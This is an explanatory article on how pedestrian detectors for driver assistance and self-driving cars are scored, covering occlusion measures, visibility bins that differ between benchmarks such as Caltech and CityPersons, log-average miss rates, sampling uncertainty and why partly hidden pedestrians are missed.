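# Pedestrian Visibility, Detector Recall and Road Safety Risk

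## What pedestrian visibility means and how detectors are scored

Pedestrian detection means finding the people in an image and marking where each one is. Self-driving cars depend on it, and so does automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes the car without the driver when it predicts a collision. Most detectors today are neural networks that learn from street images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian. They find nearly everyone in plain view but miss many people who are partly hidden by a parked car or another person. How researchers measure "partly hidden" and "missed" affects the answers to three separate questions: how many of these people detectors miss, why they miss them, and how much of the danger on the road falls on them.

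A camera frame of a city street might show a woman waiting at the kerb in full view and a man who has stepped out between two parked cars, his legs hidden by a bonnet. A child behind a delivery van might be completely hidden. A detector outputs a rectangle that fits the woman from head to feet, with a confidence score of perhaps 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the man, it may output a rectangle with a score of 0.4, a badly placed rectangle, or nothing. Even a better single-image detector would output nothing for the child, because the image contains no trace of the child.

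The child is also missing from the labels used to score the detector, because annotators mark only the people they can see. A detector that "finds 90% of pedestrians" therefore finds 90% of those who are at least partly visible. Someone about to walk out from behind a van is not counted until part of them is visible.

### From two boxes to a percentage

The visibility fraction is the share of a pedestrian's full extent that the camera can see, from 0 to 1. The occlusion level is one minus that fraction, usually given as a percentage. Neither measure accounts for lighting, so a person on an unlit road with nothing in front of them has a visibility fraction of 1. Occlusion by things such as cars, trees or signs is called object occlusion, and occlusion by other people is called crowd occlusion.

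The usual way to measure occlusion level goes back to *Pedestrian Detection*, by Dollár, Wojek and colleagues, which described the Caltech dataset of about ten hours of video from a car driving around Los Angeles. For each partly hidden person, their annotators drew one box around the visible part and another around the whole person, estimating where the hidden parts were. The occlusion level is one minus the ratio of the visible box's area to the full box's area.

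Suppose the full box around the man between the cars is 100 pixels tall and 41 wide, an area of 4,100 pixels. The bonnet hides everything below the 55th row, so his visible box is 55 pixels tall and 41 wide, an area of 2,255 pixels. His visibility fraction is 2,255 / 4,100 = 0.55, and his occlusion level is 45%.

The full box is error-prone because the pedestrian's feet are hidden. If the annotator places them ten pixels too low and the box keeps its proportions, the full area grows to about 4,960 pixels and the occlusion level rises by ten percentage points, to 55%.

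For *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) had annotators draw only a line from the top of each person's head to the midpoint between the feet. Software turned the line into a box 0.41 times as wide as it was high, the typical proportion in the Caltech data. The visible box came from an existing segmentation mask, a pixel-by-pixel outline of each person. The fixed proportions and head-to-feet line keep the boxes well aligned, which helps training, but they can also make a fully visible person count as partly occluded. Dollár and colleagues report a typical width of only 0.33 of the height in an older collection of photographs, possibly because most people in it stand still. A fully visible person of that shape fills 0.33 / 0.41, or about 80%, of the standard box and is therefore recorded as about 20% occluded.

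The CityPersons paper's formula for "occlusion ratio" can mislead anyone who copies it. Zhang and colleagues define the ratio as visible area divided by full area, which is the visibility fraction. But their standard test covers occlusion ratios from 0 to 0.35, and those limits only make sense if the ratio is one minus that fraction.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) used a coarser procedure for images from 31 European cities. Annotators drew a box around the whole person, again estimating the parts they couldn't see, and then judged which of four occlusion levels applied.

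### Matching, thresholds and error rates

A detector typically proposes several overlapping boxes for the same person. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the lower-confidence ones, on the assumption that heavily overlapping boxes show one person. The detector is then scored on the boxes that remain.

Benchmarks decide whether a detection matches a labelled person using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A match usually requires an IoU above 0.5. A box of exactly the right size but 10 pixels too far left of the man shares 3,100 pixels with his full box, and the two together cover 5,100, so the IoU is 0.61 and the detection counts. At 14 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.49 and it doesn't count. Each label can match at most one detection. An unmatched detection is a false positive, and an unmatched label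 is a false negative, or miss. Dollár and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the cut-off as long as it stayed below about 0.6.

They also matched detections against the full box in every case, even for people who were mostly hidden. When one box lies inside another, their IoU is the smaller area divided by the larger, so a detection that fits tightly around the visible part of a person has an IoU equal to that person's visibility fraction. Such a detection would just pass for the man, at 0.55, but fail for someone 40% visible. The benchmark would then record both a miss and a false positive, although the detector had put a box on a real person. A detector therefore has to predict where the rest of the body is to get credit for finding heavily hidden people.

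A system discards any detection that scores below its confidence threshold. In *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) ran two well-known detectors on the same picture of a partly hidden pedestrian. Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, produced four boxes, one of them correct with 88% confidence. SSD, which does everything in one pass, produced 84 boxes, and its one correct box had 22% confidence. With a threshold of 0.5, only Faster R-CNN detects the pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.2, both do, but SSD may also produce many false alarms.

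Recall, miss rate and false positives per image (FPPI) are calculated at a fixed threshold. Recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector finds, and the miss rate is one minus recall. FPPI is the number of unmatched detections divided by the number of images. If 100 images contain 200 labelled pedestrians, and a detector finds 150 of them with 10 false positives at a threshold of 0.5, its recall is 75%, its miss rate is 25% and its FPPI is 0.1. At a threshold of 0.2, it might find 170 with 60 false positives, which would raise recall to 85% and FPPI to 0.6.

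The EuroCity camera recorded 20 frames a second, so an FPPI of 0.1 means two false alarms every second before any filtering across frames. Braun and colleagues put the standard for driver assistance at about 90% correct detection with essentially no false alarms, and they argue that a driverless car needs to do much better.

These rates also count each appearance of a pedestrian separately. Caltech pedestrians stay in view for about five seconds on average, and the benchmark tests one frame per second, so it counts a typical person about five times. A detector that finds her in four of those frames and misses her in one has 80% recall on her, whether the miss came early, when braking would have helped, or late.

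### The log-average miss rate

Since every threshold gives a different pair of numbers, researchers like to compress the whole curve into one. The log-average miss rate (LAMR) does this by taking the miss rate at nine levels of FPPI, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and computing their geometric mean:

$$\mathrm{LAMR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9}\ln m_i\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the miss rate at the $i$-th level. If the detector never hits a level exactly, Braun and colleagues take the miss rate at the highest FPPI that stays within it. Lower is better. An invented detector might have this curve:

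| FPPI | 0.01 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 0.056 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 60% | 53% | 46% | 40% | 34% | 29% | 24% | 20% | 17% |

The logarithms of the nine miss rates add up to −9.96. Dividing by nine gives −1.107, and the exponential of that is 0.33, a LAMR of 33%.

This detector finds 40% of people at its strictest setting and 83% at its loosest, so the LAMR doesn't mean that it finds 67% of them. A car runs at one setting, which the LAMR doesn't specify. Dollár and colleagues note that the LAMR tends to be close to the miss rate at 0.1 FPPI, and on the invented curve that miss rate is 34%. But a manufacturer that can't tolerate the two false alarms a second at that setting will choose a stricter one and miss more people.

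The geometric mean also distorts the score, because it responds to proportional changes. Halving the miss rate at any one of the nine levels lowers the LAMR from 33% to about 31%. But halving it at the strict end, from 60% to 30%, finds 30 more people in every hundred, while halving it at the loose end, from 17% to 8.5%, finds fewer than nine more.

Some studies report average precision instead. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and average precision summarises it over a range of recall levels. Mean average precision, as Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues use it, averages this score over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, so it also penalises loosely fitting boxes. Dollár and colleagues preferred miss rate against FPPI for cars because there is a limit to how many false alarms per image are acceptable, regardless of how many pedestrians are present.

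### Bins that do not line up

Benchmarks rarely report results for each exact visibility fraction. They pool people into visibility bins, and each dataset has its own.

| Dataset | What annotators record | Bins | Standard "reasonable" selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Visible box and estimated full box | Partial: 1–35% occluded. Heavy: 35–80%. Above 80%: treated as fully hidden | 50 pixels or taller, no or partial occlusion |
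| CityPersons | Head-to-feet line, with the visible box from a mask | Original paper: only the reasonable range. Later papers: bare (90–100% visible), partial (65–90%), heavy (under 65%) | 50 pixels or taller, at most 35% occluded |
| EuroCity Persons | Estimated full box and a level chosen by judgement | Low: 10–40% occluded. Moderate: 40–80%. Strong: above 80% | Taller than 40 pixels, less than 40% occluded or cut off by the image edge |
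| KITTI | A verbal label | Fully visible, partly occluded, difficult to see | No percentage limit |
| nuScenes | Share of pixels visible across six cameras | 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100% visible | None |

The man between the cars, who is 45% occluded, counts as heavily occluded by the Caltech limits and moderately occluded by the EuroCity limits. *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification* (Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues, 2022) labels the EuroCity band from 40% to 80% "partial" in its tables. Caltech's "partial" band is 1–35%, so a reader who compares the two is comparing pedestrians whose occlusion levels don't overlap.

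CityPersons causes the most confusion because Zhang and colleagues set no heavy-occlusion range for their own images, and others have since used different ones. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) lists the range as a visibility fraction of 0 to 0.65. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues give it as 35–75% occluded, which is a visibility fraction of 0.25 to 0.65. Only the first range includes people who are less than a quarter visible, and they are presumably the hardest to detect. Two heavy-occlusion scores are comparable only if both papers used the same lower limit on visibility, which is worth checking before interpreting a difference of a few points.

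Annotators for KITTI, an older driving benchmark from Karlsruhe, judged by eye how visible each person was, so it has no percentages to compare. The table uses the labels that Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues report.

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a dataset for vehicles that carry cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), with some recordings made at night and in rain. The nuScenes tutorial defines visibility as the fraction of an object's pixels visible in the images from all six cameras around the car. Higher values therefore mean that more of a person is visible, the reverse of the occlusion percentages used elsewhere, and the visibility of someone at the edge of one camera's view can depend partly on the next camera's image. *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that the benchmark matches predicted objects to labelled ones by the distance between their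 centres, not by box overlap. Hidden legs therefore hurt a detector's score less than they would under the IoU rule, provided it gets the person's position right, so nuScenes recall and Caltech recall are different measurements even for equally hidden people.

### What the reasonable subset leaves out

Most headline scores refer to the reasonable subset, which is meant to cover pedestrians who are clearly visible without much context. Dollár and colleagues introduced it after finding that the sixteen detectors they tested did very badly on small and heavily hidden people. It was a fair way to tell weak detectors apart, and researchers have since made it the standard for ranking detectors. TU Delft's public ranking for EuroCity Persons sorts entries by their score on this subset, and the top entry has a LAMR of 4.2% on it and 21.6% on the occluded subset.

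Failing to detect people outside the subset doesn't count as a miss. The scoring software turns their boxes into ignore regions, where detections earn no credit either, so a detector that misses all of these people can get the same score as one that finds them.

The reasonable subset excludes many pedestrians. The median labelled pedestrian in the Caltech data is 48 pixels tall, so the 50-pixel minimum alone removes more than half. Of the roughly 126,000 Caltech boxes with some occlusion, about 10% are in the partial occlusion range that the subset includes, while 35% are heavily occluded and 44% are fully occluded. Zhang and colleagues sorted the people in CityPersons by which parts of the body are visible, and the two patterns that roughly make up the reasonable subset account for 56% of them.

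The height limit also corresponds to a different distance on each camera. Height in pixels is inversely proportional to distance, and with the Caltech camera a 1.8-metre adult is 50 pixels tall at 36 metres, or 2.4 seconds away at 55 km/h. The CityPersons images are much sharper. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a pedestrian 22 metres away is about 190 pixels tall in them, which puts the same 50-pixel limit at roughly 80 metres. "Reasonable" on CityPersons therefore includes people more than twice as far away as on Caltech.

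Some of the exclusions look strange for road safety. Caltech scoring always ignores people cut off by the edge of the image. EuroCity scoring ignores anyone sitting or lying down, which would include a person who has fallen in the road, and CityPersons scoring ignores people who are sitting or in unusual postures. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which a group crosses in front of the car and the reasonable subset excludes the pedestrian directly ahead because another person overlaps them. They address this by scoring people near the car separately, one of several attempts to weight misses by danger.

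But the subset also excludes people who are in no danger, such as the back row of a crowd on the far pavement. Pixel height and visible share indicate how hard a person is to detect, not whether the car is going to hit them.

### Measuring the body instead of the box

All the box methods model the human body poorly. A rectangle's corners include background, and if a railing or a sloping windscreen cuts across someone diagonally, no rectangle describes the part still visible. Dollár and colleagues had to code such cases as 0% occluded. These "invalid" boxes make up 11% of their occluded ones.

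Feifel and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the segmentation mask. They divide the number of pixels that belong to the person by the area of the full box. This handles diagonal edges, but even an unobstructed person scores below 1 because the corners of the box are empty. They treat anyone who scores below 0.6 as possibly occluded, a threshold they chose by trial.

Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues measure visibility by counting body parts instead of using bounding boxes. A neural network predicts 17 keypoints on each person (nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees, ankles) and gives each a visibility score. Keypoints that score below a threshold count as hidden. A second network then outlines the person's visible pixels, and a keypoint counts as visible only if it also falls inside that outline. In *Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification using Keypoint Detection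 and 2D Body Surface*, the team tested the first version of the method, which lacked this cross-check, with a threshold of 0.15.

The last step turns keypoints into area. Doctors estimate the extent of burns with the "rule of nines", which assigns each region of the body a multiple of 9% of the skin. Gilroy and colleagues adapted it to a body seen from one side. The head counts for 9%, the upper and lower torso for 18% each, each of the four arm segments for 4.5%, and each of the four leg segments for 9%, which adds up to 99%. A part counts as visible when its keypoints are visible. For example, the upper torso counts if both shoulders are visible, a thigh if the hip and knee are, and the head if any of the nose, eyes or ears is.

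By this measure, 36% of the body surface of the man between the cars is hidden, since his head, torso and arms are in view and his legs are not. The figure from the boxes is 45%, because his legs take up nearly half the height of the box but a smaller share of his body surface. The EuroCity limit is 40%, so the change in measure moves him from the occluded subset to the reasonable one.

To test the method, Gilroy and colleagues took 200 images of fully visible people, used a segmentation network to measure each body in pixels, then pasted obstacles over the people and measured again. The share of pixels still visible is about as close as one can get to a true visibility fraction, and the body-part estimate tracked it more closely than the CityPersons box calculation did. They built the test set themselves with artificial obstacles, and compared their method with no annotation scheme other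 than CityPersons. Still, one would expect the advantage from the geometry.

The method also counts self-occlusion, which other schemes overlook. A pedestrian seen in profile hides her far arm and perhaps one shoulder behind her own body, so her occlusion level rises even though nothing stands in front of her. This helps in studying which body parts a detector relies on, but it also means that a pedestrian rated 20% occluded on this scale can look quite different from one rated 20% on the Caltech scale.

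The method's main weakness is that it relies on one detector to produce the visibility labels used to test another. Gilroy and colleagues show cases where the keypoint or segmentation network missed the person because of motion blur, low resolution or clothing that blended into the background, and the detector under test is likely to perform poorly in those conditions too. The visibility percentages also change in steps, so a hidden knee causes the whole thigh and shin to be counted as hidden. Doctors adjust the rule of nines for small children and obese adults, whose proportions differ, but the adapted version uses the same percentages for everybody.

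For their later detector tests, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues used the method to label 820 people in 724 images, in ten-point bands of occlusion from 0% to 99%, and checked the complicated cases at very high occlusion by hand. They criticise the usual benchmarks for vague labels, and also because partly hidden people in ordinary street images may be far away or badly lit. A drop in recall from one broad occlusion bin to the next therefore can't be attributed to occlusion alone. Narrow bands and deliberately placed obstacles partly separate these causes, but the sample is small. Some bands hold as few as 55 people, so a single extra miss lowers recall in them by almost two percentage points.

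## How detection falls as less of a person is visible

SDS-RCNN, published by Brazil, Yin and Liu in 2017, was one of the strongest detectors on the Caltech benchmark at the time. At 0.1 false positives per image, it missed about 7.4% of people with little or no occlusion, but 58.5% of those who were heavily occluded, with 20% to 65% of the body visible. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, but they still miss a far larger share of people who are mostly hidden.

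In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector that processes an image in one pass, and tested it on held-out KITTI images. It missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians, 10% of partly occluded ones and 27% of largely occluded ones.

These are plain miss rates, and they are fairly lenient because they count low-confidence detections as successes. When the team sorted the detections into thirds by confidence, the top third contained too few heavily occluded people to analyse. A car with a strict confidence threshold would therefore miss many of the heavily occluded people that YOLOv8x found.

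Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, measured how much the threshold matters. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 EuroCity pedestrians taller than 60 pixels and compared people who had a given joint hidden with people who had it in view. For Cascade R-CNN, which refines its proposed boxes in several stages, the results for the right knee were:

| Confidence threshold | Miss rate, all pedestrians | Extra misses when the right knee is hidden |
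|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.6 points |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 6.8 points |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 9.6 points |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 12.6 points |

When a knee is hidden, the ankle usually is too, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of the knee. But it shows that occlusion can seem to affect the same detector, on the same images, very little or quite a lot, depending on a setting that the manufacturer chooses.

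A system that misses someone in one video frame can find them in a later one. *GateTrace* (2026) tested how well this works in footage of dense crowds, where the task was to register each person's crossing. ByteTrack, a program that links detections from frame to frame, registered 206 of 210 crossings by highly visible people (98%), 149 of 163 in the next visibility bin (91%), 142 of 171 in the one below (83%) and only 83 of 180 in the lowest (46%). Two other trackers that used the same detector registered 70 and 84 of the 180 crossings in the lowest bin. Crowd footage differs from the view through a windscreen, but these results suggest that extra frames don't make up for a person staying mostly hidden.

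### CityPersons and its shifting lower limit

CityPersons has the longest series of results by visibility bin. Feifel and colleagues collected the scores below, which are log-average miss rates (LAMR) on the CityPersons validation images.

| Detector | Year | Reasonable (65–100% visible) | Bare (90–100%) | Partial (65–90%) | Heavy (under 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepLoss | 2018 | 10.9 | 6.3 | 13.4 | 52.9 |
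| CSP | 2019 | 11.0 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| Beta R-CNN | 2020 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 47.1 |
| BGCNet | 2020 | 8.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| F2DNet | 2022 | 8.7 | – | – | 32.6 |

Hiding the first third of a person reduces these detectors' recall only a little, and most of the decline comes somewhere below 65% visibility. For CSP, which predicts each person's centre and height directly, the miss rate rises by about three points from the bare bin to the partial one, then by another 39 from partial to heavy.

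The heavy column probably mixes two definitions of heavy occlusion, so F2DNet's 32.6 may be a smaller improvement than it appears. *Pedestrian Detection: Domain Generalization, CNNs, Transformers and Beyond* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) defines heavy occlusion as 20–65% visible and uses a separate label for 0–65%. It lists CSP at 39.4 on the narrower range, with the same 11.0 on the reasonable subset. Leaving out people who are less than a fifth visible therefore improves CSP's heavy score by ten points without any change to the detector.

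Feifel and colleagues label their column with the wider range, but the scores they list for a Cascade R-CNN, 9.2 and 36.9, are the ones Hasan and colleagues report for the narrower range. F2DNet's figure may also come from the narrower range. If so, F2DNet improves on CSP by about 7 points; otherwise, the improvement is about 17.

The same two scores have since appeared under the name PedesFormer. An online ranking, Wizwand's *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons highly occluded (HO)*, puts a detector of that name first with 36.9 and dates it to January 2026. That date fits Luo, Hou and colleagues (2026), *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks*, which lists PedesFormer only for comparison. The paper cites Hasan and colleagues (2022) for PedesFormer, but there the scores belong to Cascade R-CNN with a Swin Transformer as its backbone, the part of the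 network that extracts visual features. The top-ranked result therefore dates from 2022 and uses the easier definition.

Luo and colleagues' detector, which they built on CSP, scores 9.2 on the reasonable subset and 37.4 on heavy occlusion. Their description of the metric gives no visibility range, so it is unclear how much they improved on CSP. They cut its heavy occlusion score by 12 points if they used the wider range, but by only two if they used the narrower one. The range can't be inferred from their table, which lists CSP's 49.3, from the wider range, next to PedesFormer's 36.9, from the narrower one.

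Another paper from the same year, *STG* (2026), reports 32.05 on heavy occlusion. Hasan and colleagues had already reached 26.9 in 2022, on the narrower range, with a CSP detector first trained on two other image collections. Unless the newer papers used the wider range, their results on heavily occluded people are worse than the best from four years earlier, although Hasan and colleagues had the advantage of extra training data.

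In February 2026, the top daytime entry in TU Delft's EuroCity ranking was still SPNet, which a Huawei team submitted in March 2020, and the newest entry dated from January 2024. Researchers may have stopped submitting, so the ranking is weak evidence of what a detector trained in 2026 could do.

### Whether the gap has narrowed

A fair comparison over time needs the same images, definitions and scoring software. Two benchmarks come close because their organisers keep the test labels secret and score every entry themselves. Hasan and colleagues add two comparisons by training Cascade R-CNN only on a benchmark's own images and then also on large outside collections. Each pair of scores below gives the LAMR on the reasonable subset, then on the occluded one.

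| Test | Earlier scores | Later scores | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, secret labels | 13.0 and 50.5 (adapted Faster R-CNN, 2017) | 7.7 and 27.1 (Hasan and colleagues' combined detectors, 2022) | 37.5 → 19.4 | 3.9 → 3.5 |
| EuroCity by day, secret labels | 10.1 and 38.1 (Faster R-CNN, 2019) | 4.2 and 21.6 (SPNet, 2020) | 28.0 → 17.4 | 3.8 → 5.1 |
| CityPersons validation | 11.2 and 37.1 (Cascade R-CNN) | 7.5 and 28.0 (with outside data) | 25.9 → 20.5 | 3.3 → 3.7 |
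| Caltech | 6.2 and 55.3 (Cascade R-CNN) | 1.7 and 25.7 (with outside data) | 49.1 → 24.0 | 8.9 → 15.1 |

Detectors now find many more heavily occluded people than they used to. The percentage-point gap between the miss rates for heavily occluded and clearly visible people has narrowed by between a fifth and a half on all four tests. The ratio between the two rates has stayed about the same on CityPersons and risen on EuroCity and Caltech, because misses of clearly visible people have fallen at least as fast, in proportion, on those three tests.

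The ratio of two LAMRs is easier to interpret than their difference. Because the LAMR is a geometric mean, the ratio is the geometric mean of the nine miss-rate ratios, one at each false-alarm level. An average EuroCity ratio of 5.1 means that SPNet is about five times as likely to miss someone in the occluded subset as someone in the reasonable subset. The difference doesn't correspond to a number of people missed at any particular setting.

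The ratio also determines what share of the remaining misses are heavily occluded people. Suppose a street has 80 clearly visible people and 20 heavily occluded ones, and treat the EuroCity scores as if they were miss rates at one setting. Faster R-CNN would miss about 8 people from each group, while SPNet would miss about 3 of the visible people and 4 of the occluded ones. Total misses would fall by about half, but the occluded group's share of them would rise from 49% to 56%.

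The Caltech ratio needs some caution because its denominator, the score on the reasonable subset, is only 1.7. Hasan and colleagues put human performance on that subset at 0.88%, so there is little room to improve, and a few wrong labels could change the ratio a lot. If the score were 2.2, the ratio would drop from 15 to below 12.

All these detectors were also trained on images much like the test images. When Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons and tested it on EuroCity, its miss rates were 17.4 and 49.3, compared with 6.9 and 33.1 for the version trained on EuroCity itself. Both datasets show European streets through similar cameras. Onyenweaku and colleagues tested detectors on less familiar scenes, using 350 street images from Lagos. The detector trained on KITTI had an average precision of 0.88 on KITTI but 0.45 on the Lagos images, where one trained on CityPersons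 scored 0.74. The Lagos images have no occlusion labels, so they don't show how much of the loss came from visible people and how much from hidden ones, but the miss rate in an unfamiliar city is probably at least as high as on a benchmark.

### Ten bands instead of two

Gilroy and colleagues built their 2022 benchmark with ten narrow bands of occlusion to find where detection starts to fail, because a "heavy" bin running from 0 to 65% visible is too wide to show this. They took some pictures from a collection made for recognising the same person in different photographs, half of which shows people behind real obstacles. They made others by pasting obstacles onto full-body pictures from the same collection, and took the rest from public datasets, including EuroCity and CityPersons.

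The seven detectors tested were all trained on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with labels for many kinds of object. Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN and R-FCN work in two stages, while SSD, SSDlite and RetinaNet work in one. CenterNet finds the centre point of each object and calculates the box around it from that point. None of the detectors was trained specifically on hidden pedestrians.

Across the whole set, CenterNet had the highest mean average precision, at 0.533, followed by SSDlite at 0.464. SSD, Mask R-CNN and R-FCN all scored about 0.41, Faster R-CNN scored 0.398, and RetinaNet was lowest at 0.361. CenterNet had the highest score in every band up to 80% occlusion, and Mask R-CNN had the highest beyond that.

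The share of people detected fell only modestly until about half of the body was hidden, then dropped markedly. RetinaNet began to fail earlier, at around 30% occlusion, while SSD and SSDlite still detected most people up to about 60%. This fits the CityPersons pattern, in which detection falls slightly under partial occlusion and much more under heavy occlusion.

SSD and SSDlite kept finding people at heavy occlusion, but they also produced roughly 100 times as many false alarms as Faster R-CNN or R-FCN, and about 16 times as many as Mask R-CNN. If a detector puts boxes all over the picture, some will land on hidden people, so SSD's high share of people found beyond 50% occlusion isn't evidence that it copes better with occlusion. Testing that would require setting all seven detectors to the same false-alarm rate, as the LAMR does. The number of false alarms barely changed between occlusion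 bands, as expected, since most of them have nothing to do with how much of a person is hidden.

Gilroy and colleagues also tested whether hidden heads explained the decline. They split the set into 568 people whose heads were visible and 252 whose heads were hidden, and ran Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and SSD on each group. Detection fell in both groups as occlusion increased.

Mean average precision makes these results somewhat harder to interpret. A detector that finds a half-hidden man but misjudges where his feet are scores lower at the stricter overlap requirements. False alarms with low confidence reduce the score only a little, because the metric ranks detections by confidence and those come last. SSDlite can therefore finish second despite producing so many of them. CenterNet's score of 0.533 doesn't mean that it finds 53% of people.

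The detectors were old even in 2022, and pasted obstacles can have unnatural edges or lighting that affect a network's output. The images are also unlike traffic because most contain a single person (820 people in 724 images), whereas EuroCity averages about nine per image by Hasan and colleagues' count. The curve therefore describes detection of a fairly isolated person behind an object and can't show how detection falls when a crowd blocks the view.

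### What else changes when people are hidden

Isolated people are also useful because ordinary street images can't show the effect of occlusion alone. On KITTI, Onyenweaku and colleagues found that occluded pedestrians were 16.9 metres away on average and fully visible ones 13.2 metres. At those distances, an occluded person is about 22% shorter in the image than a fully visible one, and small people are harder to detect even in plain view. Some of the rise in misses from 3% to 27% must therefore come from distance.

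Among the pedestrians the detector found, the share who were heavily occluded also rose with distance, from about 6% between 5 and 10 metres away to 19% beyond 20 metres. Results for heavily occluded people therefore partly reflect distance. Comparing people within one distance band would help separate the two effects, but the detector found only ten heavily occluded people between 5 and 10 metres from the camera.

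Gilroy and colleagues also ran their seven detectors on KITTI. As in their own benchmark, performance dropped from the fully visible group to the partly occluded one and again to the "difficult to see" one. However, the best detector overall was Mask R-CNN rather than CenterNet, which suggests that the two tests measure somewhat different abilities.

Many partly hidden people in street images stand behind other people. A detector can miss them because the two people's bounding boxes overlap too much, even when much of the person behind is visible. The heavy-occlusion bin combines these cases with people behind cars and walls, in proportions that differ between datasets. This may partly explain why one detector's heavy-occlusion score can differ so much between benchmarks.

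The annotator's estimate of the full box is least reliable when only a head and a shoulder are visible. A bad estimate can put the person in the wrong visibility bin, which makes neighbouring bins look more alike than they are. It can also misplace the full box, so that a sensible detection fails the overlap test and counts as a miss. Both errors should be rarer for people in full view.

Another bias makes detectors look better than they are. Annotators presumably overlook many people who are only 5% or 10% visible and label only those they can recognise, for example from a face above a car roof or a pair of legs below a van. Recall in the lowest visibility bin is therefore measured only on these more recognisable people, and recall for everyone in that bin is probably lower.

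Simulation can measure how much of a person is visible, so the labels don't have to be estimated. Onyenweaku and colleagues rendered 573 street scenes in CARLA, a driving simulator, once with obstacles and once without, and counted how many of each person's pixels the obstacles hid. This gave them exact visibility fractions for 3,293 pedestrians. They used the scenes to test a method for recognising that someone is occluded, but the same procedure could measure how recall changes with visibility while distance, light and pose are held constant. The drawback is that the people and streets are artificial.

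### How far a small bin can mislead

The smallest band in Gilroy and colleagues' benchmark holds 55 people. If a detector finds 44 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but another 55 people with the same degree of occlusion would give a somewhat different number. For a recall of $\hat p$ measured on $n$ people, a rough 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.8$ and $n = 55$, the square root is 0.054 and the margin is about 11 percentage points either way. Wilson's version of the formula, which behaves better near 0 and 100%, gives these intervals:

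| People found, out of 55 | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 80–96% |
| 44 | 80% | 68–88% |
| 33 | 60% | 47–72% |
| 22 | 40% | 28–53% |

Suppose the detector finds 44 of 55 people in one band and 39 of 55 in the next. Recall has dropped by nine points, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of 25 points to a rise of 7, so the exact band in which a curve turns downward is uncertain. The broad finding that recall falls with occlusion is much more certain, because the five bands on each side of 50% occlusion hold at least 275 people per side, enough to measure a recall near 80% to within about five points. Measuring it to within three points in a single band would take about 680 people in that band, and the whole benchmark has only 820.

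Ordinary benchmarks are larger, but their groups of hard-to-see pedestrians are often no larger. The KITTI images that Gilroy and colleagues used contain 1,669 fully visible pedestrians and only 208 in the "difficult to see" group. Counts from Onyenweaku and colleagues imply about 120 heavily occluded people in their test set, so the 27% miss rate has an uncertainty interval of roughly 20–35%. That is still clearly above the 3% miss rate for visible people, but a new detector that missed 22% of the same group would be only weak evidence of improvement.

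Video makes samples look larger than they are because the same person appears in many frames. Hasan and colleagues count 13,674 pedestrian labels in their Caltech data, but only 1,273 different people. If a detector misses a woman behind a hedge in one frame, it will probably miss her in the next, so the second miss adds little information. An accurate confidence interval has to treat each person as one observation, as Onyenweaku and colleagues did by resampling pedestrians instead of detections.

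### Results that hide the bins

Many published results don't allow any of these comparisons. Of the ten CityPersons detectors that Feifel and colleagues list, nine have a score for heavy occlusion, but only seven have separate scores for the bare and partial bins. Luo and colleagues give a heavy-occlusion score in their table but discuss only the score for the reasonable subset in the text. Hasan and colleagues report heavy occlusion for most of their experiments, but use only the reasonable subset for their widest comparison of how detectors perform on a new dataset.

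Papers sometimes present images instead of reporting recall for each visibility bin. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) attributes its recall gains mainly to occluded people, based on example images and maps of the network's attention. Such images can make a mechanism plausible, but readers need the recall and number of people in each bin to know whether the claim holds beyond the chosen examples.

The nuScenes benchmark sorts pedestrians into four visibility bins, but its standard detection score pools them all. If the 0–40% bin held a tenth of the pedestrians, a drop in recall from 60% to 30% in that bin would lower overall recall by three percentage points.

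## Why detectors miss partly hidden people and what has helped

A detector can miss a partly hidden person for several reasons. The person's box may mostly show whatever is in front of them, which lowers their score. The box may be badly placed, or non-maximum suppression (NMS) may delete it as a duplicate of the person in front. The training images may also have contained few people who looked similar. Researchers have developed remedies for each problem. In controlled comparisons, changes to the detector lower the log-average miss rate (LAMR) on heavily occluded people by up to about seven points, and training on more varied images lowers it by more.

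### A bonnet inside the man's box

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN compute features, numbers that describe each small patch of the image. For every proposed box, they resize the features inside it to a small grid, often 7 by 7 cells, and calculate one score from the whole grid. The man between the parked cars is 55% visible, so roughly 27 of his 49 cells describe him and the other 22 describe a bonnet. In the training examples, those 22 cells mostly showed legs, so the bonnet lowers his score. In *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2019) attribute many of the misses under heavy occlusion to this mixture of features.

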